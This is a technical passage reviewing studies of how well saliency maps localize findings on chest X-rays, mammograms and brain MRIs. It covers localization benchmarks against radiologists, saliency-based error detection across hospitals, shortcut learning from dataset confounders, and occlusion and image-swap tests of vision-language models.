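A low overlap score may mean that the abnormality is hard to outline. To account for this, Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well radiologists did on the same images. The test set had 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, including support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the reference are the human benchmark.

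Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally did best, so they compared this combination with the benchmark radiologists, who knew which findings were present, while the network had to detect them. To avoid penalizing the maps for missed diagnoses, they scored only the X-rays on which both the map and the reference marked the finding.

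On average over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. The network could classify a finding very well and still localize it poorly. For support devices, its AUC was 0.969, but the peak of its map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

The comparison between Grad-CAM and the radiologists depended on the metric. Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists for five findings and a significantly higher one for two, atelectasis and consolidation. For consolidation, its IoU was more than double theirs. But its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. Consolidation often has no sharp border, so two radiologists may outline the same abnormality very differently. The benchmark radiologists' highest average IoU for any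 finding was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Saporta and colleagues therefore suggest reporting both metrics, since the hit rate can show that two readers mean the same abnormality even if their outlines differ.

They also tested how the size and shape of a finding affected Grad-CAM's score. Each feature ran from 0 for the smallest value to 1 for the largest within each type of finding, and the researchers fitted a separate straight line for each feature:

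| Feature of the outlined region | Change in Grad-CAM's IoU from lowest to highest value |
|---|---|
| Size, as a share of the X-ray | +0.566 |
| Elongation (longer side of the tightest rectangle divided by the shorter) | −0.425 |
| Irregularity (share of that rectangle outside the outline) | −0.256 |
| Number of separate regions | −0.115 (not significant) |

The IoU gap between the saliency maps and the radiologists was also related to the size, elongation and irregularity of the findings, and it was largest for small findings with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is one likely reason. Grad-CAM often covered several separate abnormalities with one large patch. Part of the size effect is probably chance, because a map is more likely to overlap a large finding by accident. Radiologists benefit less from accidental overlap, so chance may also help narrow the gap for large findings.

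Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the saliency method caused the poor localization, for the reasons given in the baseball bat example. However, their benchmark shows that the task itself was not the cause, since people did better on the same X-rays.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same benchmark for networks trained at a different hospital. They trained a CNN, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both networks there, at Stanford and on VinDr-CXR images from two hospitals in Hanoi. The table shows how often the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the annotated region:

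| Annotated findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, findings in the human benchmark (520) | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all (827) | 0.541 | 0.368 | |
| NIH (191) | 0.487 | 0.188 | |
| Hanoi (1,243) | 0.327 | 0.224 | |

These results confirm the gap using newly trained networks, but they rely on the same Stanford outlines and benchmark radiologists as the 2022 study. The averages also depend on which findings are common at each hospital. DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of pleural thickening cases in Hanoi. An average of earlier annotations, like the one Arun and colleagues used, would have shown how much of the heart's score comes from its fixed position.

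### Early evidence on maps and correct answers

These gaps don't show whether a good map is a sign of a correct answer. Maps that find only half of all abnormalities could still be useful if they find them mainly when the classifier is right.

Saporta and colleagues found that the IoU of Grad-CAM maps tended to be higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network is confident of a positive finding. But they blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a chosen level, which set the IoU to zero for many low-confidence predictions. This would produce some correlation even if confidence had no effect on where the map's bright areas lay. Blanking does not affect hits, and they found a positive correlation between confidence and hits for only four of the ten findings.

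The mammography study provides a more direct comparison. When Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers that the network had detected, Grad-CAM's hit rate stayed at 41% and the other two methods gained one percentage point each. Since the network missed 31% of the cancers, the maps must have hit missed cancers about as often as detected ones (roughly 40% of the time for Grad-CAM).

Chapagai and colleagues found that correct diagnoses came with better maps in one of their two networks at Stanford and worse maps in the other. DenseNet-121's maps hit 68.7% of the abnormalities it reported, compared with 54.1% of all annotated ones. ViT-B/16's maps hit 15.1% of the abnormalities it reported, compared with 36.8% of all annotated ones. Grad-CAM generally worked poorly on this transformer.

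All these comparisons need a radiologist's outline, which a hospital does not have for a new patient. A hospital that wants to use maps to warn of errors therefore needs a measure that does not require an outline.

### A measure that needs no lesion outline

Chapagai and colleagues tested such a measure, which they call anatomical enrichment. A segmentation program finds the lungs and heart on each X-ray, and the researchers draw a slightly enlarged outline around them to define the chest region $R$. Enrichment is the energy-based score $E$ for this region, divided by the region's share of the image:

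$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{E}{|R|/|B|}$$

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the saliency, enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map scores 1, and the highest possible score in this example is 2. Hospitals frame the chest differently, and without dividing by the region's share of the image, those differences would change the scores of maps that behave in the same way.

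The researchers then asked whether enrichment could separate right answers from wrong ones. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network from 25,554 X-rays. Their main analysis covered decisions in which a network reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of these reported findings were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

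A warning would have been especially useful at the new hospitals, because the networks made different errors there. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH, but with the same probability cutoff it detected only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well, so the problem was mainly the cutoff.

For comparison, the researchers used the network's confidence, measured by how far its output lay from the cutoff for reporting the finding. The table gives the probability that a correct report gets a higher value than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows how much this probability changed when the researchers added enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence.

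| Hospital and network | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, DenseNet-121 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| NIH, ViT-B/16 | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Stanford, DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Stanford, ViT-B/16 | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi, DenseNet-121 | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi, ViT-B/16 | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

The error detector is a logistic model with two inputs, the network's confidence and the change in its output when the X-ray is mirrored. The researchers fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment as a third input and once without. They tested both versions on the other half and at the new hospitals. This setup imitates a hospital receiving a detector that the developer has already calibrated.

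Adding enrichment helped negligibly, if at all. The 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 in all six cases, and the same limit holds for decisions in which the network did not report a finding. The network's confidence was only a modest guide to errors, but it was far more useful than the maps.

The result is limited because the chest region is too broad to distinguish a map on the lesion from one on the wrong lung. The region contains, on average, 96% to 99% of the area of the radiologists' annotations, but a map on either lung can score equally well. Nearly all of DenseNet-121's maps were concentrated on the chest, with a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong reports. The study shows that concentration on the chest is not a useful sign of a correct answer. It leaves open whether a finer measure, such as whether the map marks the right lobe of the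 lung, would do better.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

Part of the reason why maps add so little lies in how a network like DenseNet-121 computes its score. Class activation mapping applies to this type of network, whose class score $y^c$ is a weighted sum of the averages of its final feature maps $A^k$, plus a constant $b_c$, the bias. The map $M^c$ uses the same feature maps and weights $w_k^c$ without the averaging, so over the $Z$ positions of the grid its values add up to

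$$\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = Z\,(y^c - b_c)$$

DenseNet-121's grid in this study has 10 by 10 positions. If the score for "pneumonia" is 3 above the bias, the map's values must add up to 300. The network would give the same score whether the values were 3 at every position or 75 at each of four positions over one lung and 0 elsewhere.

The response on the map is strong because the score is high, so treating the response as confirmation of the score counts the same evidence twice. For this type of network, Grad-CAM is the same map with its negative values set to zero and the rest divided by $Z$, so it comes from the same calculation.

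Unlike the score, the map shows where the evidence lies. Enrichment measures only this, because doubling every value in the map leaves it unchanged. In the study, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence for reported findings, so it could have added new information. It did not, Chapagai and colleagues explain, because a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

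The transformer does not average its feature maps in this way, so the identity does not apply to it. Enrichment was equally unhelpful for the transformer, including when the researchers computed it from maps produced by LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

### A relation that reverses between hospitals

For DenseNet-121, enrichment was informative on its own in Hanoi (0.618), but adding it to the detector made the detector worse there. At NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the logistic model gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071 on a standardized scale). In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the weight from NIH had the wrong sign.

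The relation at NIH was very weak, with a score of 0.484 and a confidence interval that includes 0.5. The reversal was therefore from a nearly absent relation at one hospital to a moderate one in the opposite direction at another.

Most of the change probably reflects which findings the network reported at each hospital. Within single findings, the median score for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so enrichment barely predicted correctness at either. The mix of findings can still create a relation, as it does with infiltration, whose maps have low enrichment at both hospitals. At NIH, DenseNet-121 reported infiltration 4,263 times, and 3,893 X-rays had that label, so most of the reports could have been right. In Hanoi, it reported infiltration 195 times, but only 58 X-rays had the label, so at least 70% of the reports were wrong. These reports add many wrong answers with low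 enrichment to the Hanoi results, which makes enrichment seem to predict correctness when findings are pooled.

The labels may contribute too. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels. Some apparent false positives in the NIH data are probably real findings that the labels missed.

Recalibrating the detector with local labels did not solve the problem. In Hanoi, the refitted model gave enrichment a positive weight of 0.348, but the gain for reported findings was only 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024. Selecting reports by confidence worked better than selecting them by enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reports were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised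 the share of wrong reports from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Wrong answers with well-placed maps

A map can also highlight a real abnormality when the network's answer is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined such cases in 15,000 training images from VinDr-CXR, using boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks: DenseNet-121, a newer CNN called ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, and a transformer called Swin-B. Even when the networks were right, overlap with the boxes was modest, and the highest score for saliency concentration in the boxes was 0.153.

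The audit separates out false positives in which the network names the wrong finding on an X-ray that does contain an abnormality. For these, Zain and colleagues compared the saliency inside the boxes with the level expected by chance, which they calculated analytically. Pooled over the three networks, the maps exceeded that level by 9.8%, a difference that is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. A radiologist who sees such a heatmap on diseased tissue may accept the wrong name for the disease. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among radiologists about what to call a finding.

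Zain and colleagues divide missed findings into two kinds. In an "attentive" miss, the map marks the abnormality but the network does not report it. In a "blind" miss, the map does not mark it either. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Because the heart is large and its position is fixed, a map could easily mark it by chance, and Zain and colleagues describe a null comparison only for false positives.

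The audit also included a weight-randomization test. After randomization, the maps' correlation with the originals was 0.51 for DenseNet-121, which the audit classed as a marginal failure, 0.26 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.16 for Swin-B. The DenseNet maps therefore deserve less trust than the others. The audit covers one dataset, and it left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis because it explained only the most probable class.

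Chapagai and colleagues found a similar pattern in misses. When DenseNet-121 output no finding, its maps were usually more concentrated on the chest if there was a finding it had missed than if there was none. In Hanoi, enrichment was higher for the miss in 78% of comparisons between a miss and a correct negative. Many of these misses were probably near misses, with some evidence detected but too little to reach the network's cutoff. Most of this information is already available from the network's confidence, since the output in a near miss is close to the cutoff.

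Missed findings were also the only errors for which the maps clearly improved the detector. After the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, adding enrichment raised its score at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to get this benefit. Chapagai and colleagues think it should use them to adjust the cutoffs and confidence scores rather than refit the detector. This is sensible, because a badly placed cutoff made DenseNet-121 miss many edema cases at Stanford.

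## Whether a map on the abnormality shows that the model relies on it

Consider a simplified classifier that adds up evidence of disease on chest X-rays. Its logit starts at −1.5. A lesion adds 1, and the printed marker of one hospital adds 3, because that hospital treated most of the sick patients in the training data:

$$z = -1.5 + L + 3M$$

$L$ is 1 if the lesion is present and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is defined the same way for the marker. The classifier predicts disease if $z$ is above zero. One X-ray shows both a lesion of 100 pixels and a marker of 600 pixels.

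A faithful map divides each contribution among the pixels that produced it. Each lesion pixel gets 1/100 = 0.01 and each marker pixel gets 3/600 = 0.005, so the peak is on the lesion and the map scores a hit in the pointing game. The map also scores well on other metrics. On a 100 by 100 image, the lesion covers 1% of the area and has 25% of the saliency, an energy lift of about 5 bits. With a cutoff at 60% of the map's maximum, only the lesion remains, and its IoU with a correct outline is 1.

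Removing each feature gives a different impression:

| What the X-ray shows | Logit | Probability of disease | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and marker | 2.5 | 92% | Disease |
| Marker only | 1.5 | 82% | Disease |
| Lesion only | −0.5 | 38% | No disease |
| Neither | −1.5 | 18% | No disease |

This classifier would call every patient at the one hospital sick and every patient elsewhere healthy, so the lesion changes the probability but never the diagnosis. The hit is therefore weak evidence of what decides the diagnosis, even though the map and the annotator's outline are both correct. The hit also depends on how many pixels the marker covers, which doesn't affect the diagnosis. If the hospital printed the same marker on 200 pixels, each would get 0.015, and the hit would become a miss with no change in the logit.

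Part of the dispute over medical maps comes from the phrase "the model relies on the lesion", which can stand for three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses the lesion | Removing the lesion lowers the score more than removing similar tissue elsewhere | True |
| The classifier uses only the lesion | Changing anything else leaves the score the same | False |
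| The classifier uses the lesion for the right reason | The score follows the lesion's medically relevant properties | Unknown |

The last claim is unsettled because $L$ could stand for the shape of a tumour or for a metal clip that a surgeon left inside it, and the map would peak in the same place either way.

### Shortcuts in medical datasets

Real networks have learned features like the hospital marker. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) cites pneumonia networks that had learned to recognize the hospital system, because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. It also cites evidence that COVID-19 detectors learned confounding features instead of the intended signs.

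COVID-19 datasets were prone to this problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes one that merges NIH X-rays with a collection from the website GitHub. The NIH X-rays come from a single hospital and predate the pandemic, so every COVID-19 case comes from the GitHub collection, which has many sources. Any feature that reveals an image's source therefore helps to predict the label. A "Clever Hans effect" is this kind of shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

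Haynes and colleagues tested COVID-19 classifiers by covering the lungs in the images. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that this did not affect the performance of some networks first trained on ImageNet. Those networks evidently did not need the lungs. They may still have used the lungs when they were visible, since two sources of evidence can each be enough. A cover shaped like the lungs also still shows their outline. But a heatmap on the lungs would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the networks needed them.

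Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours with high accuracy without any information about the tumours themselves. They attribute this shortcut to the way radiologists selected two-dimensional slices from the full scans. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one will probably include the anatomy of that region, which indicates the tumour type.

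Akter and colleagues used this dataset for their brain-scan study, in which the maps rarely hit the pituitary tumours. Even a much higher hit rate would not have ruled out the shortcut, because a network can use both the tumour and the surrounding anatomy.

### Whether maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects

If the hospital marker is missing from an X-ray, a faithful map of the simplified classifier puts all its saliency on the lesion, because nothing else adds to the classifier's score. A developer who checked maps only on X-rays from other hospitals would see perfect localization and no sign that the classifier also relies on the marker.

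Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children before puberty.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that a network had assigned to another class, and counted how many moved to the target class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class. This check measures the effect of changing the images, so it does not depend on any map.

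The researchers made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and compared them using structural similarity (SSIM):

| Question | Maps compared | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map find a shortcut that the developer already suspects? | The shortcut network's map of an image with the signal, and the signal's true location | Similar |
| Would the maps alert a developer who has no images with the signal? | The two networks' maps of images without the signal | Different |
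| Do the maps raise false alarms? | The two networks' maps of images with the signal | Different |

The maps could confirm a known, visible shortcut such as the tag or the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur. When the shortcut was unknown, no method could conclusively detect it. The maps also sometimes suggested that a normal network relied on the signal, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment.

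The maps that fail on images without the signal may still be faithful, because a faithful map cannot mark a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to confirm a suspected signal by making maps of images that contain it, for the class that it predicts. Developers can follow this advice only if they already suspect a particular signal.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a concept-based explanation (which measures how much the output depends on a named feature), the most influential training images, or only the predictions.

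Without the warning, no explanation helped people detect the shortcut. With it, only the concept-based explanation helped, and only for visible shortcuts. SmoothGrad did not help even when people knew what to look for. The study tested only one saliency method with people, and radiologists may notice oddities on an X-ray that lay people miss in a photograph of a dog. But it directly tested whether heatmaps help people detect shortcuts, which is what developers hope they will do.

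*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts after all. Like the study it responds to, it uses explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. The two positions are partly compatible, because explanations can contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of network even if people don't notice it. But a hospital usually has only one network and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

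### How maps have helped to find artefacts

Maps are more useful for finding shortcuts when someone examines many of them together. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, developed a statistical analysis of maps across large datasets to find shortcuts. If a classifier normally reacts to moles but reacts to a coloured plaster in a few hundred photographs, the maps for those photographs may form a group that a person can inspect.

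Pahde and colleagues built a longer procedure around this idea and applied it to four medical tasks, three with images and one with heart recordings:

1. A program searches for images with unusual maps or unusual activity inside the network, and a person decides whether what they share is an artefact.
2. From these examples, the program computes a direction $h$ in the network's internal activity that separates images with the artefact from images without it.
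3. It gives every other image a score, $s = h^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the network's activity for image $x$. A person checks the highest-scoring images, and the program recomputes $h$ with the corrected labels.
4. A saliency method explains $s$ instead of the class score, which produces a map of the artefact's location.
5. The developers use these labels and maps to make the network unlearn the artefact, and then test it again.

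The artefacts included plasters and rulers in photographs of skin lesions and pacemakers on chest X-rays. Plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a melanoma classifier can learn to use a plaster as evidence that a lesion is benign. The researchers report finding and reducing such biases in CNNs and transformers.

This success is evidence that maps are useful, but it does not support localization scores. The search selects maps for being unusual, not for overlapping a lesion. People then judge the candidates, and the final test checks the revised network. The map in step 4 also explains an image's resemblance to the artefact examples, so it can show where a plaster is without showing how much the diagnosis depends on it.

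The procedure's developers acknowledge that it has limits. A slight colour shift from a different scanner has no specific location, so a map can't mark it. Some artefacts also overlap the medical evidence. For example, a pacemaker's wires run into the heart, so a classifier for enlarged hearts could use the wires and still produce a map inside the heart's outline.

### Mammograms of dense and non-dense breasts

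Jaheen combined localization scores with a direct test of whether a classifier uses the lesion. The study examined whether saliency maps work equally well for women with dense and non-dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because it looks white, as many cancers do.

The main analysis covers 1,345 mammogram views with cancer from 751 patients, 632 of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense ones. The images are digitized films from a public dataset. Jaheen trained three types of CNN to tell malignant from benign lesions, with five versions of each, so that every view could be tested on a network trained without that patient's images. The maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. A map scored a hit if its peak was within 5 mm of the outlined cancer.

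Grad-CAM's peak fell on 44% of the cancers in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense ones. A randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits cannot explain the difference. The table gives the gaps as dense minus non-dense, so negative values mean worse results for dense breasts. The adjusted column compares similar cases, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

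| Measure | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lift, Grad-CAM (bits) | −0.86 (−1.23 to −0.51) | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
| Energy lift, Integrated Gradients (bits) | −0.62 (−0.80 to −0.45) | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Energy lift, occlusion (bits) | −1.27 (−1.72 to −0.84) | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Grad-CAM | −14.1 (−19.3 to −9.2) | −7.6 (−12.4 to −2.0) |
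| Hits per 100 cancers, Integrated Gradients | −10.4 (−14.9 to −5.9) | −3.7 (−8.5 to 1.3) |
| Hits per 100 cancers, occlusion | −12.7 (−17.4 to −8.1) | −6.8 (−11.3 to −1.9) |
| Lesion-specific reliance (logit) | −0.34 (−0.52 to −0.16) | −0.24 (−0.46 to −0.02) |

The adjustment accounts for the type and size of the lesion, the size of the breast, the view and several other factors. Lesion type mattered most. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the cancers in dense breasts and 31.8% of those in non-dense breasts. They scored 1.81 bits lower than masses, which are solid lumps.

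After adjustment, only occlusion still had a statistically significant gap in energy lift, and most of it came from EfficientNet networks. In the main statistical model, lesion type and the other factors were assumed to affect all three saliency methods equally. A statistical test favoured letting these effects differ between methods, and all three gaps were then about −0.2 bits, with none significant. For hits, the adjusted gaps of Grad-CAM and occlusion were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

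The adjusted gap may not be the fair one. If dense tissue hides masses, a larger share of the cancers that doctors find in dense breasts will be calcifications. Lesion type is then partly a consequence of density, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits. The unadjusted gap, whatever its cause, describes the maps that these patients would receive.

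Two controls suggest that the classifiers contributed to the unadjusted gaps. A simple filter that marks small spots standing out from their surroundings, without using a classifier, scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts. All three saliency methods had larger gaps than the filter, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for occlusion. Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights showed no gap, so Grad-CAM's gap depended on what the networks had learned.

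### Lesion-specific reliance

The last row of the table does not use saliency maps. To measure lesion-specific reliance (LSR), Jaheen fills in the lesion and a 5 mm margin around it with values from the surrounding tissue, and records how far the calibrated logit drops. The program then does the same for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracts their average drop:

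$$\mathrm{LSR} = \Delta(\text{lesion}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta(R_j), \qquad n \le 5$$

$\Delta$ is the drop in the logit, and $R_j$ is the $j$-th comparison region. A positive value means the classifier relies on the lesion more than on other tissue. The subtraction removes the general effect of altering an image, which a plain deletion test does not remove.

The classifiers relied less on cancers in dense breasts. The unadjusted gap of 0.34 corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the odds of malignancy. The adjusted gap is less certain, because its confidence interval almost reaches zero and Jaheen added that analysis after the main one. The maps did better than a random ranking of pixels in 94% to 99% of views on a separate faithfulness test based on ROAD.

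A low localization score has several possible causes, and these results help distinguish them. If the maps were worse in dense breasts but the classifiers used the same evidence, LSR should be about equal in the two groups. It was lower in dense breasts, so part of the localization gap probably reflects a difference in what the classifiers used. The classifiers also separated malignant from benign lesions less well in dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.755 against 0.820. But Jaheen compares groups of patients, so it does not show that a hit on a particular mammogram goes with greater reliance on that cancer.

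LSR also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the fill removes the signs of cancer without adding new ones, and smoothing away a cluster of calcium specks changes the image differently from smoothing away a large mass. The second is that the outline and its margin contain all the evidence. Evidence further away, such as distorted tissue, would lower the score. The third is that the comparison regions show how the network reacts to the fill itself. The test leaves out 69 of the 1,345 views because they had no suitable comparison region.

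Even a perfect LSR is evidence only that the classifier uses the lesion. In the example with the hospital marker, filling in the lesion lowers the logit by 1 and filling in ordinary tissue changes nothing, so LSR is 1. That score is correct, but it doesn't reveal that the classifier also uses the marker. Jaheen's comparison regions all lie inside the breast, so they could not reveal the use of a marker printed elsewhere on the film either.

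### A developer's claim of genuine grounding

Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, draws a much stronger conclusion from localization. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe the company's own model, which answers questions about X-rays in text. They made heatmaps for its answers and counted a hit if the highlighted region fell within the annotated one:

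| Dataset | Correct answers | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| FracAtlas (bone fractures) | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| MS-CXR (chest findings) | 61.2% | 90.2% |

On MS-CXR, the model highlighted the right region far more often than it gave the right answer. Mall and colleagues take this as evidence of "genuine visual grounding rather than post-hoc rationalisation", and compare the model to a radiologist who looks at the right spot but misjudges it. They also defend using hits instead of IoU, reasonably arguing that a model can use the right region without its map tracing a lesion's exact border.

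The percentages also support a less favourable reading. The heatmaps may land on the usual location of the finding named in the question, whatever the X-ray shows. Even if every correct answer came with a hit, at least 29.0% of all cases (90.2 − 61.2) combined a wrong answer with a hit. Wrong answers make up 38.8% of cases, so at least 74% of them came with a hit. The evaluation doesn't report a chance level that would test this reading. On FracAtlas, at least 11.5% of cases combined a correct answer with a miss. If hits with wrong answers are evidence of grounding, these cases should count against it.

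The comparison with a radiologist rests on the disputed assumption that the heatmap records what the model used in the way that an eye tracker records where a person looked.

Mall and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activity. For each of 17 chest findings, they identified a direction in that activity, added or subtracted it, and measured the logit of the word for that finding. Subtracting the direction lowered the logit for all 17. But for eight of them, including pneumothorax and atelectasis, adding it also lowered the logit, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. For eight others, adding it raised the logit, which is better evidence that the model uses those internal representations. The test leaves the X-ray unchanged, so it cannot show that the model's evidence came from the highlighted region.

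The technical report describes its explanation methods as exploratory and not validated. A direct check would be to cover the highlighted region and see whether the answer changes, and to replace the X-ray with a normal one and see whether the heatmap moves.

### Covering the marked region and swapping the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues ran this kind of check on other models, also with boxes from MS-CXR. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about findings and changed only the image. Two of the systems were language models that received no image, and one of these answered 91.8% of the MS-CXR questions correctly, because the finding was present in every case and the model nearly always answered yes. Correct answers to such questions are therefore not evidence that a system used the X-ray.

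The researchers then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. A system that uses the image should tend to change its answer if the new X-ray has the opposite label for the finding, and to keep it if the label is the same. Four systems behaved this way. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes for every X-ray, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether the label was opposite or the same.

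The table shows the share of correct answers that changed for the four systems that used the image. RAD-DINO is an image-only classifier, and the other three also take the question as input. The last column shows the results when the researchers covered a region of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

| System | X-ray with opposite label | X-ray with same label | Marked box covered | Other region covered |
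|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| RAD-DINO | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

For all four systems, covering the marked box changed more answers than covering the other region, so the boxes contain something the systems use. But most correct answers stayed correct when the box was covered. RAD-DINO followed the label of a swapped X-ray most closely yet depended least on the box, so a system that uses the image does not necessarily rely on the marked region.

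The contrast is greatest for enlarged hearts, whose boxes the radiologists had all rated accurate. Covering the heart changed 48.0% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers but only 1.0% of RAD-DINO's. RAD-DINO may have used other signs of heart disease or the black rectangle itself, which is as wide as the heart it covers.

These rates understate how much the systems use the boxes, because the test counts only changed answers. In the example with the hospital marker, removing the lesion lowers the logit but never changes the diagnosis, so this test would count the lesion as unused. RAD-DINO's results fit this pattern, with an average confidence of 68.7% for answers that changed when the box was covered and 91.2% for answers that did not. Some of the unchanged answers probably lost support without crossing the cutoff. A test that records the change in the logit, as Jaheen's does, would detect this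 partial use. Other boxes for the same finding also stayed visible in 176 of the 452 cases, which may have kept some answers from changing.

Swapping the X-ray has the opposite weakness. It detects any use of the image, but a patient with pneumonia may also have more tubes and a different type of scan than a patient without it. The model's answer may therefore change to match the new X-ray's label because of those differences rather than the pneumonia itself.

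### Using the abnormality for the right reason

Covering a region shows that something in it matters, but not which property of the region the classifier uses. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) approached this question by removing one kind of information from the whole brain. It trained the same type of CNN on eight versions of the scans. Some showed the whole head, and others showed only the brain after a program had removed the skull. Six versions were binarized, so every pixel was either black or white.

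Binarizing removes most of the contrast between tissues but keeps much of the brain's outline, and the networks still classified the scans well. The later version of the study, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, concludes that removing the skull steers networks towards using the brain's volume. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) likewise warn in *An unexpected confounder* that brain shape can be used to classify MRI scans.

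A heatmap of such a network could lie entirely on the brain, even on regions that shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and covering those regions could lower the score. A network that recognized diseased tissue would give the same two results as one that measured the outline left by the skull-removal program.

Whether the network is wrong to rely on the outline is partly a medical question. Loss of brain volume is a well-established sign of Alzheimer's disease, so a network that measures it is using relevant information. The researchers object that the preprocessing artificially introduces the cue, and a network that depends on it may fail when another hospital prepares its scans differently. Testing that would require scans of the same patients prepared in both ways. A radiologist's annotation would not help, because the brain is in the same place in both.
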